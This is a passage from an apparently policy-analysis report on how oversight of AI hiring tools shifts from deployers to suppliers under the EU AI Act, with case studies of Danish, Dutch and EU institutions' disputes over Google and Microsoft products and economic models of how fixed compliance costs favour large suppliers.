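Deployers may fail to check AI for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does not fix another. The table applies these reasons to the recruitment agency.

| Obstacle | How it might appear at the agency | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The recruiter has a year of results for men and women but cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance | Training, or a few hours of a statistician's time |
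| Access | The supplier will not say which details in a CV affect the ranking | A legal or contractual right to the information |
| Time | The recruiter could read 30 rejected CVs a week but has interviews all day | Protected hours for checking |
| Money | The owner wants an independent test and cannot afford one | A subsidy, or a test whose cost several agencies share |
| Incentive | The owner suspects a fault but expects only trouble from finding it | Inspections, penalties, or clients who ask for results |

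Members of large hospital systems have more money, more experts and probably more influence over suppliers than independent hospitals. Any of these could explain why they test more, and the hospital survey cannot separate them all. Nong and her colleagues suggested that hospitals might skip tests because of cost, because they lack technical capacity or a financial incentive, or because they underestimate the harm or believe nobody requires testing. The survey did not ask hospitals which of these reasons applied.

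The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that hospitals also tested tools for billing and outpatient follow-up less often than tools for clinical care. Managers may think that billing errors matter less, although a patient who receives a bill she cannot pay may put off treatment. A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because a hospital has the same statisticians for both kinds of tool.

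In city government, the clearest obstacle is lack of access to suppliers' test results. Training a purchasing officer to interpret results will not help if the supplier sends none. In New York, employers' incentives seem more important, because an outside auditor does the technical work and the employer only has to commission it. Employers can avoid the audit by deciding that the law does not apply to them, and in the law's first two years the city was unlikely to challenge that decision.

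One obstacle can also hide another, because a buyer with no technical knowledge may not know what to request and so may never discover that the supplier would have refused. The agency's owner could find out which obstacle he faces by asking the supplier which parts of a CV affect the ranking and how many suitable applicants the tool rejected in testing. If the supplier answers but he can't interpret the figures, he needs a few hours of expert help. If the supplier refuses, an expert could still test the tool with invented CVs, but only if the contract allows it.

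## How oversight passes from the deployer to the supplier

A recruitment agency that cannot test its CV-screening tool has to rely on the supplier's word, and usually comes to do so gradually. The recruiter follows the supplier's instructions and keeps the default settings because she has no basis for choosing others. She watches the supplier's dashboard instead of reading rejected CVs. The owner accepts a certificate instead of a test, and a promise of compensation instead of an investigation. The supplier ends up doing most of the checking, while the agency keeps its legal duties as a deployer.

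### What each arrangement transfers

| Arrangement | What the supplier takes over | What the agency still has to do in law |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Deciding what the tool is for and which problems overseers should look for | Follow the instructions and assign a competent overseer |
| Default settings | Choosing, for example, how many applicants the tool puts forward | Answer for its own use of the tool with those settings |
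| Monitoring dashboard | Choosing what to measure and when to display a warning | Monitor the tool, and suspend it if there is reason to suspect a risk |
| Certificate | Producing evidence about the tool or the supplier's procedures | All its duties as a deployer |
| Indemnity | Paying some of the agency's losses | Answer to regulators and applicants |
| Other contract terms | Whatever the supplier agrees to, such as warning of updates or allowing tests | The same duties, whatever the contract says |

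The AI Act limits what a supplier may leave out of the instructions. Article 13, which Osborne Clarke reproduce, requires the instructions to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, the oversight measures and any changes the supplier has already planned. They must give results for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". A supplier could decide that this means men and women but not people with gaps in employment. If it designed the dashboard on the same basis, the recruiter could check it every morning without seeing the fault.

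Certificates are easy to misread. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An auditor who certifies a supplier confirms that it has such a management system, without testing whether a particular tool ranks applicants fairly. The CE marking on a high-risk system is the provider's own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. As Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, the Act lets providers of many such systems assess themselves. Hiring tools are among these systems. The owner's tool could therefore carry a CE marking and come from a certified supplier without any outsider having tested it.

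An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and contracts often cap it. If the agency pays €6,000 a year and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the agency bears €44,000 of a discrimination claim that costs €50,000. The supplier must also be able to pay, which gives a cautious buyer a reason to prefer a large company to a start-up that may not exist in three years.

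A customer that accepts unclear contract wording may be accepting an unlawful data transfer and could face criminal liability, according to advice the Danish data protection authority gave in January 2026 (Goldschmieding, 2026, *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*). The advice concerned contracts that let a supplier send data outside the EU in special cases. The authority told customers to look for open-ended terms, ask the supplier what they meant, and either have them removed or rule out the transfers in writing. The agency's owner could do this only if he could recognise an open-ended term.

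### Articles 27(2) and 25 of the AI Act

Under Article 27(2), a town council that must assess a hiring tool's impact on fundamental rights may rely on the provider's existing assessment "in similar cases". A supplier that already has one could save the council weeks of work.

The council would still have to decide whether its case was similar to the one assessed. An assessment of hiring office workers in a large city may miss risks in hiring carers in a rural district, where many applicants have taken time off work to look after relatives. The provider is also assessing its own product, so it has little reason to dwell on faults that might put off customers.

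Article 25 deals with deployers that change what they bought. A deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

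The third case could easily apply to a small agency. If the recruiter told a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the agency would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and would have to register the system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by sharing documentation and known failures and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. It can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, and the agency would have to meet the requirements without its help.

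Article 25 discourages the agency from repairing the tool. Recruiters can still override a bad ranking, because an override does not modify the system. But if the agency paid a contractor to retrain the tool to ignore employment gaps, the agency might become the provider, whereas it would remain a deployer if the supplier made the same change. Changes planned in the conformity assessment do not count as modifications for this purpose, so a tool with many approved settings is safer to adapt. Buyers with unusual needs may therefore prefer suppliers that have already served many kinds of customer.

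### The cost of vetting an unknown supplier

Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that a buyer spends €8,000 on vetting an unknown supplier and €1,000 on vetting a certified one. If their tools are equally good, the unknown supplier must be €7,000 cheaper to win the sale. For a buyer of n seats, or user accounts, the discount per seat has to be:

(8,000 − 1,000) / n

That is €7 a seat for a buyer of 1,000 seats and €350 for a buyer of 20. If the certified supplier charges €300 a seat, the small buyer pays €7,000 in total: €6,000 for the tool and €1,000 for vetting. Vetting the unknown supplier would cost more than that, so that supplier would lose the sale even if its tool were free. The large buyer would switch to the unknown supplier for a discount of just over 2%.

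These figures cover a single year. A buyer that kept the tool for five years could spread the cost of vetting, and the discount would fall to €70 a seat each year, unless updates forced the buyer to vet the tool again. A certified start-up would have the same advantage over an uncertified multinational, though many buyers probably trust a famous name as much as a certificate.

The example applies only to buyers that vet their suppliers, and many do not. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, inspected the use of digital learning tools in 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that schools were adopting hundreds of tools without assessing them well enough. A buyer that skips the vetting saves the €8,000, so the cost cannot affect its choice.

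A familiar supplier may not be cheap to vet either. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, takes 245 pages to assess Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. A 40-person firm that attempted anything similar would spend far more than €1,000, so its saving from choosing Microsoft would come mainly from trusting the company's name instead of assessing the product.

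### The case for relying on the supplier

Relying on the supplier is often sensible. Legal economists argue that the law should place responsibility on the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, which they call the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose 1,000 agencies use the same faulty tool. If each spent €2,000 looking for the fault, they would spend €2 million in total, and some would miss it. If the supplier could find and fix it for €50,000, the cost would be €50 per agency.

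The supplier may also have better evidence, if it can pool results from all its customers and find patterns that no single recruiter would see. Because it controls the software, a complaint from one agency can lead to a fix for every customer. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers.

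Some harms are easier for the deployer to prevent than for the supplier. IBD (2025), the information security service of the Dutch municipalities, warned that organisations do not always restrict access to their files properly. Copilot can then use documents that the person asking should not see. Microsoft does not know which of a council's files are confidential, but the council can ask the staff who wrote them.

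A supplier that can fix its tool cheaply may still not do so if it pays little when the tool rejects good applicants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault, but claimants must still prove a defect, a type of damage that the law covers, and a causal link. Someone who lost the chance of a job interview would struggle to show such damage. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to obtain evidence about AI systems.

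### Danish schools and Google

Data protection disputes show how reliance on a supplier works in practice, because the GDPR also makes the customer responsible for a product it did not build. The Danish dispute began in 2019, when a father in Helsingør complained that his eight-year-old son's name and school were visible on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local (2024). The computer was a Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software. About half of Denmark's municipalities used Chromebooks in schools, and DK Nyt reports that most had handed them out with the default settings, although the laptops needed manual configuration.

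In July 2022, the Danish regulator banned Helsingør from processing personal data with Google Workspace, Google's package of online office and teaching tools. The ban would last until the municipality provided adequate documentation and brought its use into line with the law, according to EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*. The regulator suspended the ban that September, then ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to map where pupils' data went and to change their contracts. Their national association, KL, did the mapping with Google's help and sent a final reply with 32 annexes in June 2023. This showed that Google was using some of the data for its own purposes.

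In January 2024, the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet (2024), decided that municipalities could share pupils' data so that Google could provide its services and keep them secure, but had no clear legal basis for sharing it to improve Google's products or develop new features. The regulator suggested three remedies. The municipalities could stop sending the data, which would probably require Google to build a way of blocking it. Google could stop using the data for these purposes, or parliament could pass a clearer law. Unless it gave up the products, no municipality could arrange any of these alone. Yet the regulator addressed its order to the municipalities, and failing to comply was punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison.

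The regulator's IT security specialist, Allan Frank, said that standard IT products had complex contracts that changed often, so customers easily lost track of what happened to their data. But he did not accept a supplier's market position as an excuse for breaking the law.

KL asked the government for a legal basis and negotiated with Google, which agreed in June 2024 to give up the disputed uses, DK Nyt reported. Frank wanted the municipalities to be able to check that Google kept its promise. The regulator accepted the solution that summer but left other questions open, including the municipalities' responsibility for Google's subcontractors (DK Nyt, 2024).

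That question led to another decision in January 2026, in which the regulator seriously criticised 51 municipalities over data that Google's subcontractors handled outside the EU. According to Goldschmieding, the regulator said the municipalities could have avoided the situation by assessing the product before they acquired it. The regulator also said that a customer cannot lawfully buy and use a product that processes personal data unless it can establish what processing takes place. By that standard, an agency that cannot find out what its supplier does with applicants' CVs should not use the tool.

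Other regulators have penalised the customer. Iceland's data protection authority fined five municipalities a total of 12.8 million krónur over primary schools' use of Google's education services, according to IAPP's *Iceland DPA issues ISK12.8M in edtech fines*. Across Europe, CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Public Sector & Education* (2026) counts 327 GDPR fines on public bodies and educational institutions, worth more than €37 million, though many did not involve a supplier's product.

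### The Dutch government and Microsoft

SLM Rijk, a unit of the Dutch justice ministry, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Its memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) announced the results of a data protection assessment of Copilot. SLM worked with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch schools and universities, and de Ranitz's *Microsoft Update* reports that they found four high risks.

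The assessment gave them specific demands to take to the supplier. Microsoft promised to tell SLM more by 4 April 2025 about what data it collected through Copilot, why it collected them and how long it kept them. It also promised to look for ways for customers to evaluate the accuracy of what Copilot wrote about people. After what PPC Land calls extensive negotiations, SURF lowered two of the four high risks to medium in September 2025. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), a reassessment by the consultancy Privacy Company, lists two medium and nine low risks. According to Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, a further reassessment in May 2026 found that all four original high risks had been mitigated or reduced. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, but Privacy Company's earlier results also showed reduced risks.

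A school or ministry that wants Copilot still has to assess its own use, and de Ranitz describes the central assessment as support for that work. This also makes Copilot less work to vet than a rival that nobody has assessed. A small Dutch firm with a more private assistant would have to persuade each school to examine it from scratch. Central assessments can therefore protect small deployers and also strengthen the suppliers that a government chooses to assess.

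### The European Commission and Microsoft

Even an organisation with a large legal service and its own IT department can lose track of what its supplier does. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365. It reported in *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission had also failed to work out which data would go to which recipients in which countries.

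The EDPS attributed all the infringements to the Commission, although Microsoft and its subcontractors handled the data. It gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to comply and to stop sending data to countries without adequate protection.

Sixteen months after the decision, Wiewiórowski (2025), the head of the EDPS, wrote in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission was "now in control". The Commission had amended its contract to specify the data, purposes and permitted countries. But some of the improvement depended on Microsoft, which had finished a system for keeping data within Europe, with some exceptions, and was moving more of its staff and data centres there.

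EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission made the new terms available to other EU institutions that use the same contract. The EDPS had examined only certain provisions and did not confirm that the Commission complied with the rest of the law. Contracts also have limits. According to PPC Land, Microsoft executives admitted under oath in June 2025 that they could not guarantee to protect European data from US government access.

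The faults in these disputes were discovered through a parent, regulators, specialist assessors and a mapping exercise that a regulator had ordered. No school or office seems to have found them through routine monitoring. Fixing them required the supplier's cooperation, and the customers who obtained it were a group of municipalities, a national government and the Commission. A recruitment agency with 20 seats has far less bargaining power, although it may benefit if a supplier changes its product for all customers.

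The disputes are weaker evidence that vetting costs steer buyers to large suppliers. The customers already used Google or Microsoft, and nobody checked whether they would have chosen differently if vetting had been cheaper. Most of the faults also concerned where data went and what the supplier used it for, which a contract can restrict. A supplier can promise fair rankings in a contract too, but someone would have to test the tool to know whether the supplier had kept that promise.

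### A model of lock-in and proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson use a mathematical model to explain "proxy compliance", in which a supplier can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm. The model has one supplier, one deployer and a regulator that usually needs evidence to penalise the supplier.

The supplier moves first. It chooses how easy its system is to audit, t, and how much it does to prevent harm, e. The deployer buys the system only if t reaches a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk without any prevention. The probability of usable evidence is:

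p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

Evidence is more likely when the system is easier to audit or the deployer monitors it more closely, and α and β set how much each contributes. The supplier's expected penalty is proportional to (θ − e) × (p + Δ), where Δ represents audits that depend on neither the supplier's cooperation nor the deployer's monitoring.

Monitoring costs the deployer money, so it is worthwhile only if the deployer can use the findings to obtain compensation or a better deal. Lock-in makes this harder. If switching supplier costs s, the deployer can hope to recover only a share δ/(1 + s) of its loss, instead of δ.

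Burnat and Davidson show that the supplier meets only the minimum for auditability, because going further would cost money and expose it to more penalties. A locked-in deployer monitors less, so evidence becomes rarer and the supplier does less to prevent harm. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 without prevention, and 0.37 with high switching costs (s = 9) and no independent audits. Cutting the switching cost to 1 reduces it to 0.27. Strong independent audits reduce it to zero at either switching cost, because the level of auditing needed in the example doesn't depend on how locked in the deployer is.

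Certificates have some value in the model because raising the minimum for auditability makes harm less likely, provided the requirement makes the system easier to check. A management certificate that leaves the system as opaque as before would not have this effect.

Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their model covers a single supplier at one point in time and that they did not calibrate its numbers to real data. The model cannot show whether lock-in concentrates a market, because it has no competing suppliers. In the model, penalties fall on the supplier, whereas the Danish and EU regulators issued their orders to the customers. Google and Microsoft still made changes, so pressure can reach a supplier through its customers, which the model leaves out.

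The model's least realistic assumption for a non-expert deployer is that the deployer can see how much the supplier has done to prevent harm. Monitoring can be expensive in the model, though, which has the same effect as lock-in because the deployer's choice depends on the cost of monitoring multiplied by (1 + s). If monitoring cost five times as much as in the worked example, as it might for an agency that had to hire a statistician, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 would reduce the probability of harm only from about 0.41 to 0.37.

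## How fixed compliance costs favour large suppliers

A compliance cost that is the same for every supplier is hardest on those with few customers and can reduce the number of suppliers in a market. Two simple economic models show how, but evidence from American firms only partly supports them. The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act trace back to a single 2021 study.

### The break-even number of customers

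Suppose a supplier of CV-screening tools charges each customer €10,000 a year and spends €4,000 a year serving that customer. It also has fixed costs of €300,000 a year, mostly developers' salaries. These figures are invented. If F is the fixed cost, p the price and c the cost per customer, the supplier breaks even when its number of customers is:

q = F / (p − c)

Each customer contributes €6,000 towards the fixed costs, so the supplier needs 50 customers to cover them. A new law that adds €200,000 a year in fixed compliance costs raises the number needed to about 83. If the law instead adds €1,000 per customer, each customer contributes €5,000 and the supplier needs 60.

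Under the fixed-cost law, every supplier would pay €200,000. Under the other, which costs €1,000 per customer, a supplier with 60 customers would pay €60,000, one with 200 would pay €200,000, and one with 2,000 would pay €2 million. A large supplier therefore has a reason to prefer rules with fixed costs, even demanding ones.

A small supplier with 50 customers would have to charge each of them €4,000 more to recover €200,000. Whether they would pay depends on how much better its tool suits them than a rival's.

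### The number of suppliers a market can support

Steven Salop published a model of this kind of competition in 1979. Customers are spread evenly around a circle with a circumference of 1, and each position stands for the kind of tool a customer wants, such as one suited to warehouse jobs or to nursing. Suppliers are spaced equally around the same circle. Each customer buys one tool and bears a cost of t times the distance to its supplier, where t measures how much customers care about fit. When t is low, they will take almost any tool if it is cheap.

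With n suppliers, neighbours are 1/n apart. Suppose one supplier charges p₁ while its neighbours charge p. A customer at distance x from that supplier is indifferent between it and the nearest rival when:

p₁ + tx = p + t(1/n − x)

The supplier wins everyone up to distance x on both sides, so its market share is 2x, or 1/n + (p − p₁)/t. Each extra euro on its price earns one euro from every customer it keeps, but loses it 1/t of the market. The most profitable price balances these two effects. Since the suppliers are identical, they all end up charging:

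p = c + t/n

Each supplier earns a margin of t/n on 1/n of the market. If the market's total size is 1, that makes t/n² before fixed costs. New suppliers enter while t/n² is larger than F, and entry stops when the two are equal:

n = √(t/F)

Suppose the screening tools have 500 customers and a poor fit costs each of them €60,000 per lap of the circle. Then t for the whole market is 500 × €60,000, or €30 million. With fixed costs of €300,000, n is √100, so the market supports ten suppliers. Each has 50 customers and a margin of €6,000, as in the break-even example. No customer is more than a twentieth of a lap from a supplier, so a poor fit costs at most €3,000.

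Raising fixed costs to €500,000 reduces n to √60, or about 7.7. This is a fall of about 23%, whatever the value of t. With equal market shares the HHI is 10,000/n, so it rises from 1,000 to about 1,290. The price rises from €10,000 to about €11,750 because each supplier has fewer close rivals. At the new price, a supplier needs about 65 customers to break even, compared with 83 if the price had stayed at €10,000.

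An extra cost of €1,000 per customer would leave n at ten. Every supplier would raise its price by €1,000, and in the model every customer would still buy. In practice, some customers would probably stop buying, which would shrink the market.

The suppliers in Salop's model are identical, so it predicts how many remain but not which ones leave. The break-even calculation suggests that those with the fewest customers would leave first. Their departure can reduce total costs, because free entry in the model produces twice as many suppliers as would minimise the combined cost of running them and of products that suit customers poorly.

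### When the prediction fails

The number of suppliers falls in the model because F rises for all of them while demand stays the same. If the law instead exempted suppliers with fewer than 60 customers, a new supplier would still need only 50 to survive. But it might then avoid growing, because at the old price it would lose money with 60 to 83 customers.

Suppliers might also buy compliance work more cheaply than they could do it themselves. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) proposes "compliance as a service", in which a specialist firm spreads the cost of dealing with regulators over many start-ups. If such a firm charged €20,000 for work that would cost the supplier €200,000, the supplier would need about 53 customers instead of 83.

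A rule can also bring in customers who had not trusted the product. In the example, demand would have to grow by two thirds, from 500 customers to about 833, for the market to keep ten suppliers. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, reports that companies say the AI Act strengthens public trust and puts competitors on an equal footing. This makes some growth in demand plausible but does not show that customers would buy more, let alone two thirds more.

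### Compliance costs by size of firm

The most thorough evidence on how compliance costs vary with firm size comes from the United States. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of firms' wage bills spent on complying with rules. It scores 19,636 job tasks by whether they involve regulation, then combines the scores with data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. If a firm paid a safety manager $80,000 and half of that job was compliance, $40,000 would count as compliance spending.

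The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition, and 3.33% by a broad one that included tax. The share was highest in firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. Trebbi and Zhang repeat these figures in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* under the same title.

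By these figures, the largest firms spent a share about 25% higher than the smallest did, so the burden does not fall steadily as firms grow. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence that exemptions and lighter rules protect small firms, which would explain why the burden rises at first. They found no sign that differences in enforcement played a large role.

Above 500 employees, the pattern fits the fixed-cost model. Large firms concentrate compliance work among specialists, whom small firms cannot afford to employ. The share of compliance work that specialists do is almost three times as high in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50. The peak is less pronounced in manufacturing and utilities than in finance and retail.

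A 20-person AI supplier might be less well protected than the average small American firm, because the AI Act lets small providers write simpler documentation but does not exempt them from the main requirements for high-risk systems. The American measure also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants and does not separately count the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up procedures, both of which matter to new suppliers. Its data do not include firms that regulation deterred from opening.

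Trebbi and colleagues cite two studies that looked more directly at entry and small firms. List and colleagues (2003) found that air-quality regulation greatly reduced the opening of new plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990. Thomas (1990) found that Food and Drug Administration regulation had large negative effects on small pharmaceutical companies. Both findings fit the prediction that regulation can keep out or weaken small competitors. But factories and drug trials need far more capital than most software, so the effects on AI application firms could be smaller.

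### The source of the 17% figure

Two claims recur in debates about the AI Act: compliance costs 17% of what an AI system costs, and it can cost a small firm €400,000. Both figures go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). Researchers led by the think tank CEPS finished this study for the European Commission in April 2021, while the Act was still a proposal.

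The 17% figure is based on a hypothetical average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. Its supplier would spend an estimated 343 hours a year meeting requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy, which would cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and data (€500) would bring the total to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

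The €29,277 is a yearly cost for each system, whereas the €170,000 is a one-off development cost. At that rate, a supplier that sold the system for five years would spend about €146,000 on compliance, equal to 86% of the development cost. The researchers expected the work to become quicker with practice, which would reduce the total.

Suppliers would do some of this work, such as testing accuracy, without a law. Allowing for this reduced the cost to €18,629, or 11%, in the study's projection for 2025. But the researchers assumed that existing practices could cover at most half of the cost, and they had no survey of what firms actually did. Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. Most experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and doubling the rate for the 343 hours, with no other changes, would raise the full cost to about €40,000, or 24%.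 Only 27 of those hours were for human oversight, or about half an hour a week, which could hardly cover the time a deployer's staff would need to review outputs.

### The source of the €400,000 figure

The €400,000 mainly covers setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for developing and checking products) and taking one product through a conformity assessment. The figure comes from interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who drew on experience with medical devices and described a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system. When Renda and colleagues presented the estimates at a workshop, six of 11 respondents considered them the most realistic.

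The table breaks down the estimate. The last column combines the study's remarks with the rule that providers of some high-risk systems, including hiring tools, may assess their own products.

| Cost | Amount | How often | Who could avoid all or most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | Once per firm | A firm that already has one |
| Train staff | €1,600 | Once per firm | Nobody |
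| Outside audit of the quality system | €32,550–65,100 | Once per firm | A provider that may assess itself |
| Set up an information-security system | €30,000 | Once per firm | A firm that already has one |
| Outside audit of the security system | €32,550 | Once per firm | A provider that may assess itself |
| Document the quality system | €3,200 | Once per firm | Nobody |
| Document the product | €10,000–30,000 | Once per product | Nobody |
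| Outside review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 | Once per product | A provider that may assess itself |
| Yearly outside audit | €9,000 | Every year | A provider that may assess itself |
| One full-time employee to maintain the system | €62,400 | Every year | A firm that already employs someone for this |

The one-off costs are between €193,000 and €330,050, and the yearly costs are €71,400, so the first year could cost up to €401,450. The €29,277 for meeting the five requirements is a separate estimate, so a new provider might have to pay that as well.

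At most €37,500 of the one-off cost relates to the product itself. A supplier with ten products could spread the rest across them, reducing its one-off cost per product from about €330,000 to about €67,000. These costs therefore favour firms with many products as well as those with many customers.

A firm that already had a quality management system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 in one-off costs. A supplier of hiring tools could also avoid paying for outside audits and reviews. Even if it had to set up everything else from scratch, it would pay at most about €225,000 in one-off costs and €62,400 a year.

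The supplier in the break-even example would need about 23 more customers if it spread €330,050 over five years and paid a further €71,400 each year, compared with 67 more if it charged the whole €401,450 to one year. A start-up would still have to find most of the money before its first sale, which is harder for a firm with no revenue.

Renda and colleagues also estimated that a firm with 50 employees would pay up to €319,000. Halving the firm's size thus reduces the cost by only a fifth and raises the cost per employee by 59%. But this result follows from their assumption that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed, so it is not independent evidence that small firms pay more per employee. They thought the initial cost could deter new firms from developing high-risk systems but would matter less to firms that had already invested. Some interviewees said they might avoid producing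 regulated AI altogether.

### How others used the two figures

Mueller's 2021 press release for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, was titled *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The €31 billion matches the sum of the CEPS-led study's highest projections for 2021 to 2025. Those projections assume that the Act covers every AI system in the EU and that no firm already does any of the required work.

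CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to both assumptions. The study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and had allowed for work that firms already do. On that basis, its highest projections for the five years total about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. These totals are uncertain because the true share of high-risk systems was unknown.

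Mueller applied the €400,000 to a typical small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS pointed out that only providers need a quality management system, so a recruitment agency that bought a screening tool would not pay this cost directly, though it might pay part of it through a higher price.

The Commission rejected the Center for Data Innovation's €400,000 estimate for small businesses, according to Tech Monitor. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) says Commission staff left the cost of a quality management system out of the official impact assessment because most companies making AI already had one. However, Renda and colleagues wrote that SMEs were less likely to have one. The omission makes the law look cheaper than it would be for a new competitor, which would still have to pay for a system that established firms already have.

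Haataja and Bryson emphasise in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS-led study are different sources. They note that the Commission excluded some of the study's cost categories, and that the Center for Data Innovation seemed to have missed this. They also ask the Commission to explain parts of its analysis further.

Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the €400,000 would cut an SME's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. This treats the first-year cost as typical. In later years, the study's €71,400 would take about 7% of the same profit. But €10 million is the EU's turnover limit for a small enterprise, and most SMEs have a far lower turnover. A firm with a turnover of €2 million and the same margin would make a profit of €200,000 a year, half the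 first-year cost.

Later work cites these figures without most of their conditions. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) write that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense and could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. They do not mention the firm with 100 employees and no quality management system. The starting cost has some importance for their argument, which is that software could make compliance cheaper by automating it.

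### One supplier's account of its costs

Wu and Liu think the 17% is far too low. They were the chief operating officer and chief executive of PerceptIn, a start-up that made small driverless vehicles. The company spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment project, 2.3 times the roughly $150,000 it spent on research and development.

In one European city, officials asked PerceptIn for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. The company had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the regulatory process, but the process took 400 days and $200,000 because each answer led to more questions. In China, the company spent $300,000 a year on testing and demonstrations because no testing standards existed. In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years on preparation and publicity before it could win officials' confidence.

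These are actual costs rather than projections, but the figures come from the company's own executives, and none is a cost of complying with the AI Act. They cover physical vehicles on public roads in several countries, and include work that a supplier of CV-screening software would not need to do, such as planning for 40 kinds of road accident. Some of the spending in Japan was marketing, which may also have helped the company win customers.

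The costs also recurred with each project, so they were not fixed for the company as a whole. A larger rival would have had to pay them again in each new city, though it could probably have reused some test results. Its main advantage may have been that it could survive a bill 20 times larger than expected. A start-up with $150,000 in the bank could not have paid the extra $190,000 in the European city.

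Wu and Liu also compare two imaginary firms, a small one with $2 million in revenue and a "tech giant" with $20 million. Both start with fixed compliance costs of $200,000. When these costs triple, the small firm's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while the large firm's falls only from 22% to 20%. The example illustrates how fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue, but the result follows from the numbers Wu and Liu chose.

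### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Industry groups used higher figures during the debate over the 2026 amendment. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which lobbies for technology companies, said that an SME developing a high-risk system could face €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that. The €319,000 matches the CEPS-led study's upper estimate for a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system. That estimate includes the first year's running costs, and the €150,000 is more than twice the study's estimate of €71,400 a year for later years.

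DIGITALEUROPE also cited studies that put initial costs at €600,000, including certification and staff, and said this would reduce SMEs' profits by 30–40%. If an SME bore the whole cost in one year, those percentages would imply an annual profit of €1.5 million to €2 million, which few start-ups make. A hiring-tool supplier that assessed its own compliance could avoid much of the certification cost. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), adds that makers of high-tech machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules.

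Reading the rules is another fixed cost. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, reports that a small legal-technology firm faced about 1,000 pages of relevant rules, more than it could study systematically. At 20 pages an hour, one person would need 50 hours to read them once, whether the firm had five employees or 5,000. Working out what the rules meant for its product would take longer.

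Developers of general-purpose models face fixed costs too. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that five people would need to work full-time for three months to make one model compliant. The same work would occupy both people in a two-person start-up for seven and a half months.

The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimated that the amendment would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The estimate predates later changes, such as the decision to weaken companies' AI literacy duty rather than remove it as proposed. The Commission relied mainly on its own analysis and did not prepare a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no meaningful alternatives to compare.

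The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates for the EU's digital package simplistic and one-sided. It warned that looser rules could strengthen large foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. For example, if the changes made the law less certain, large companies could more easily pay lawyers to interpret it.

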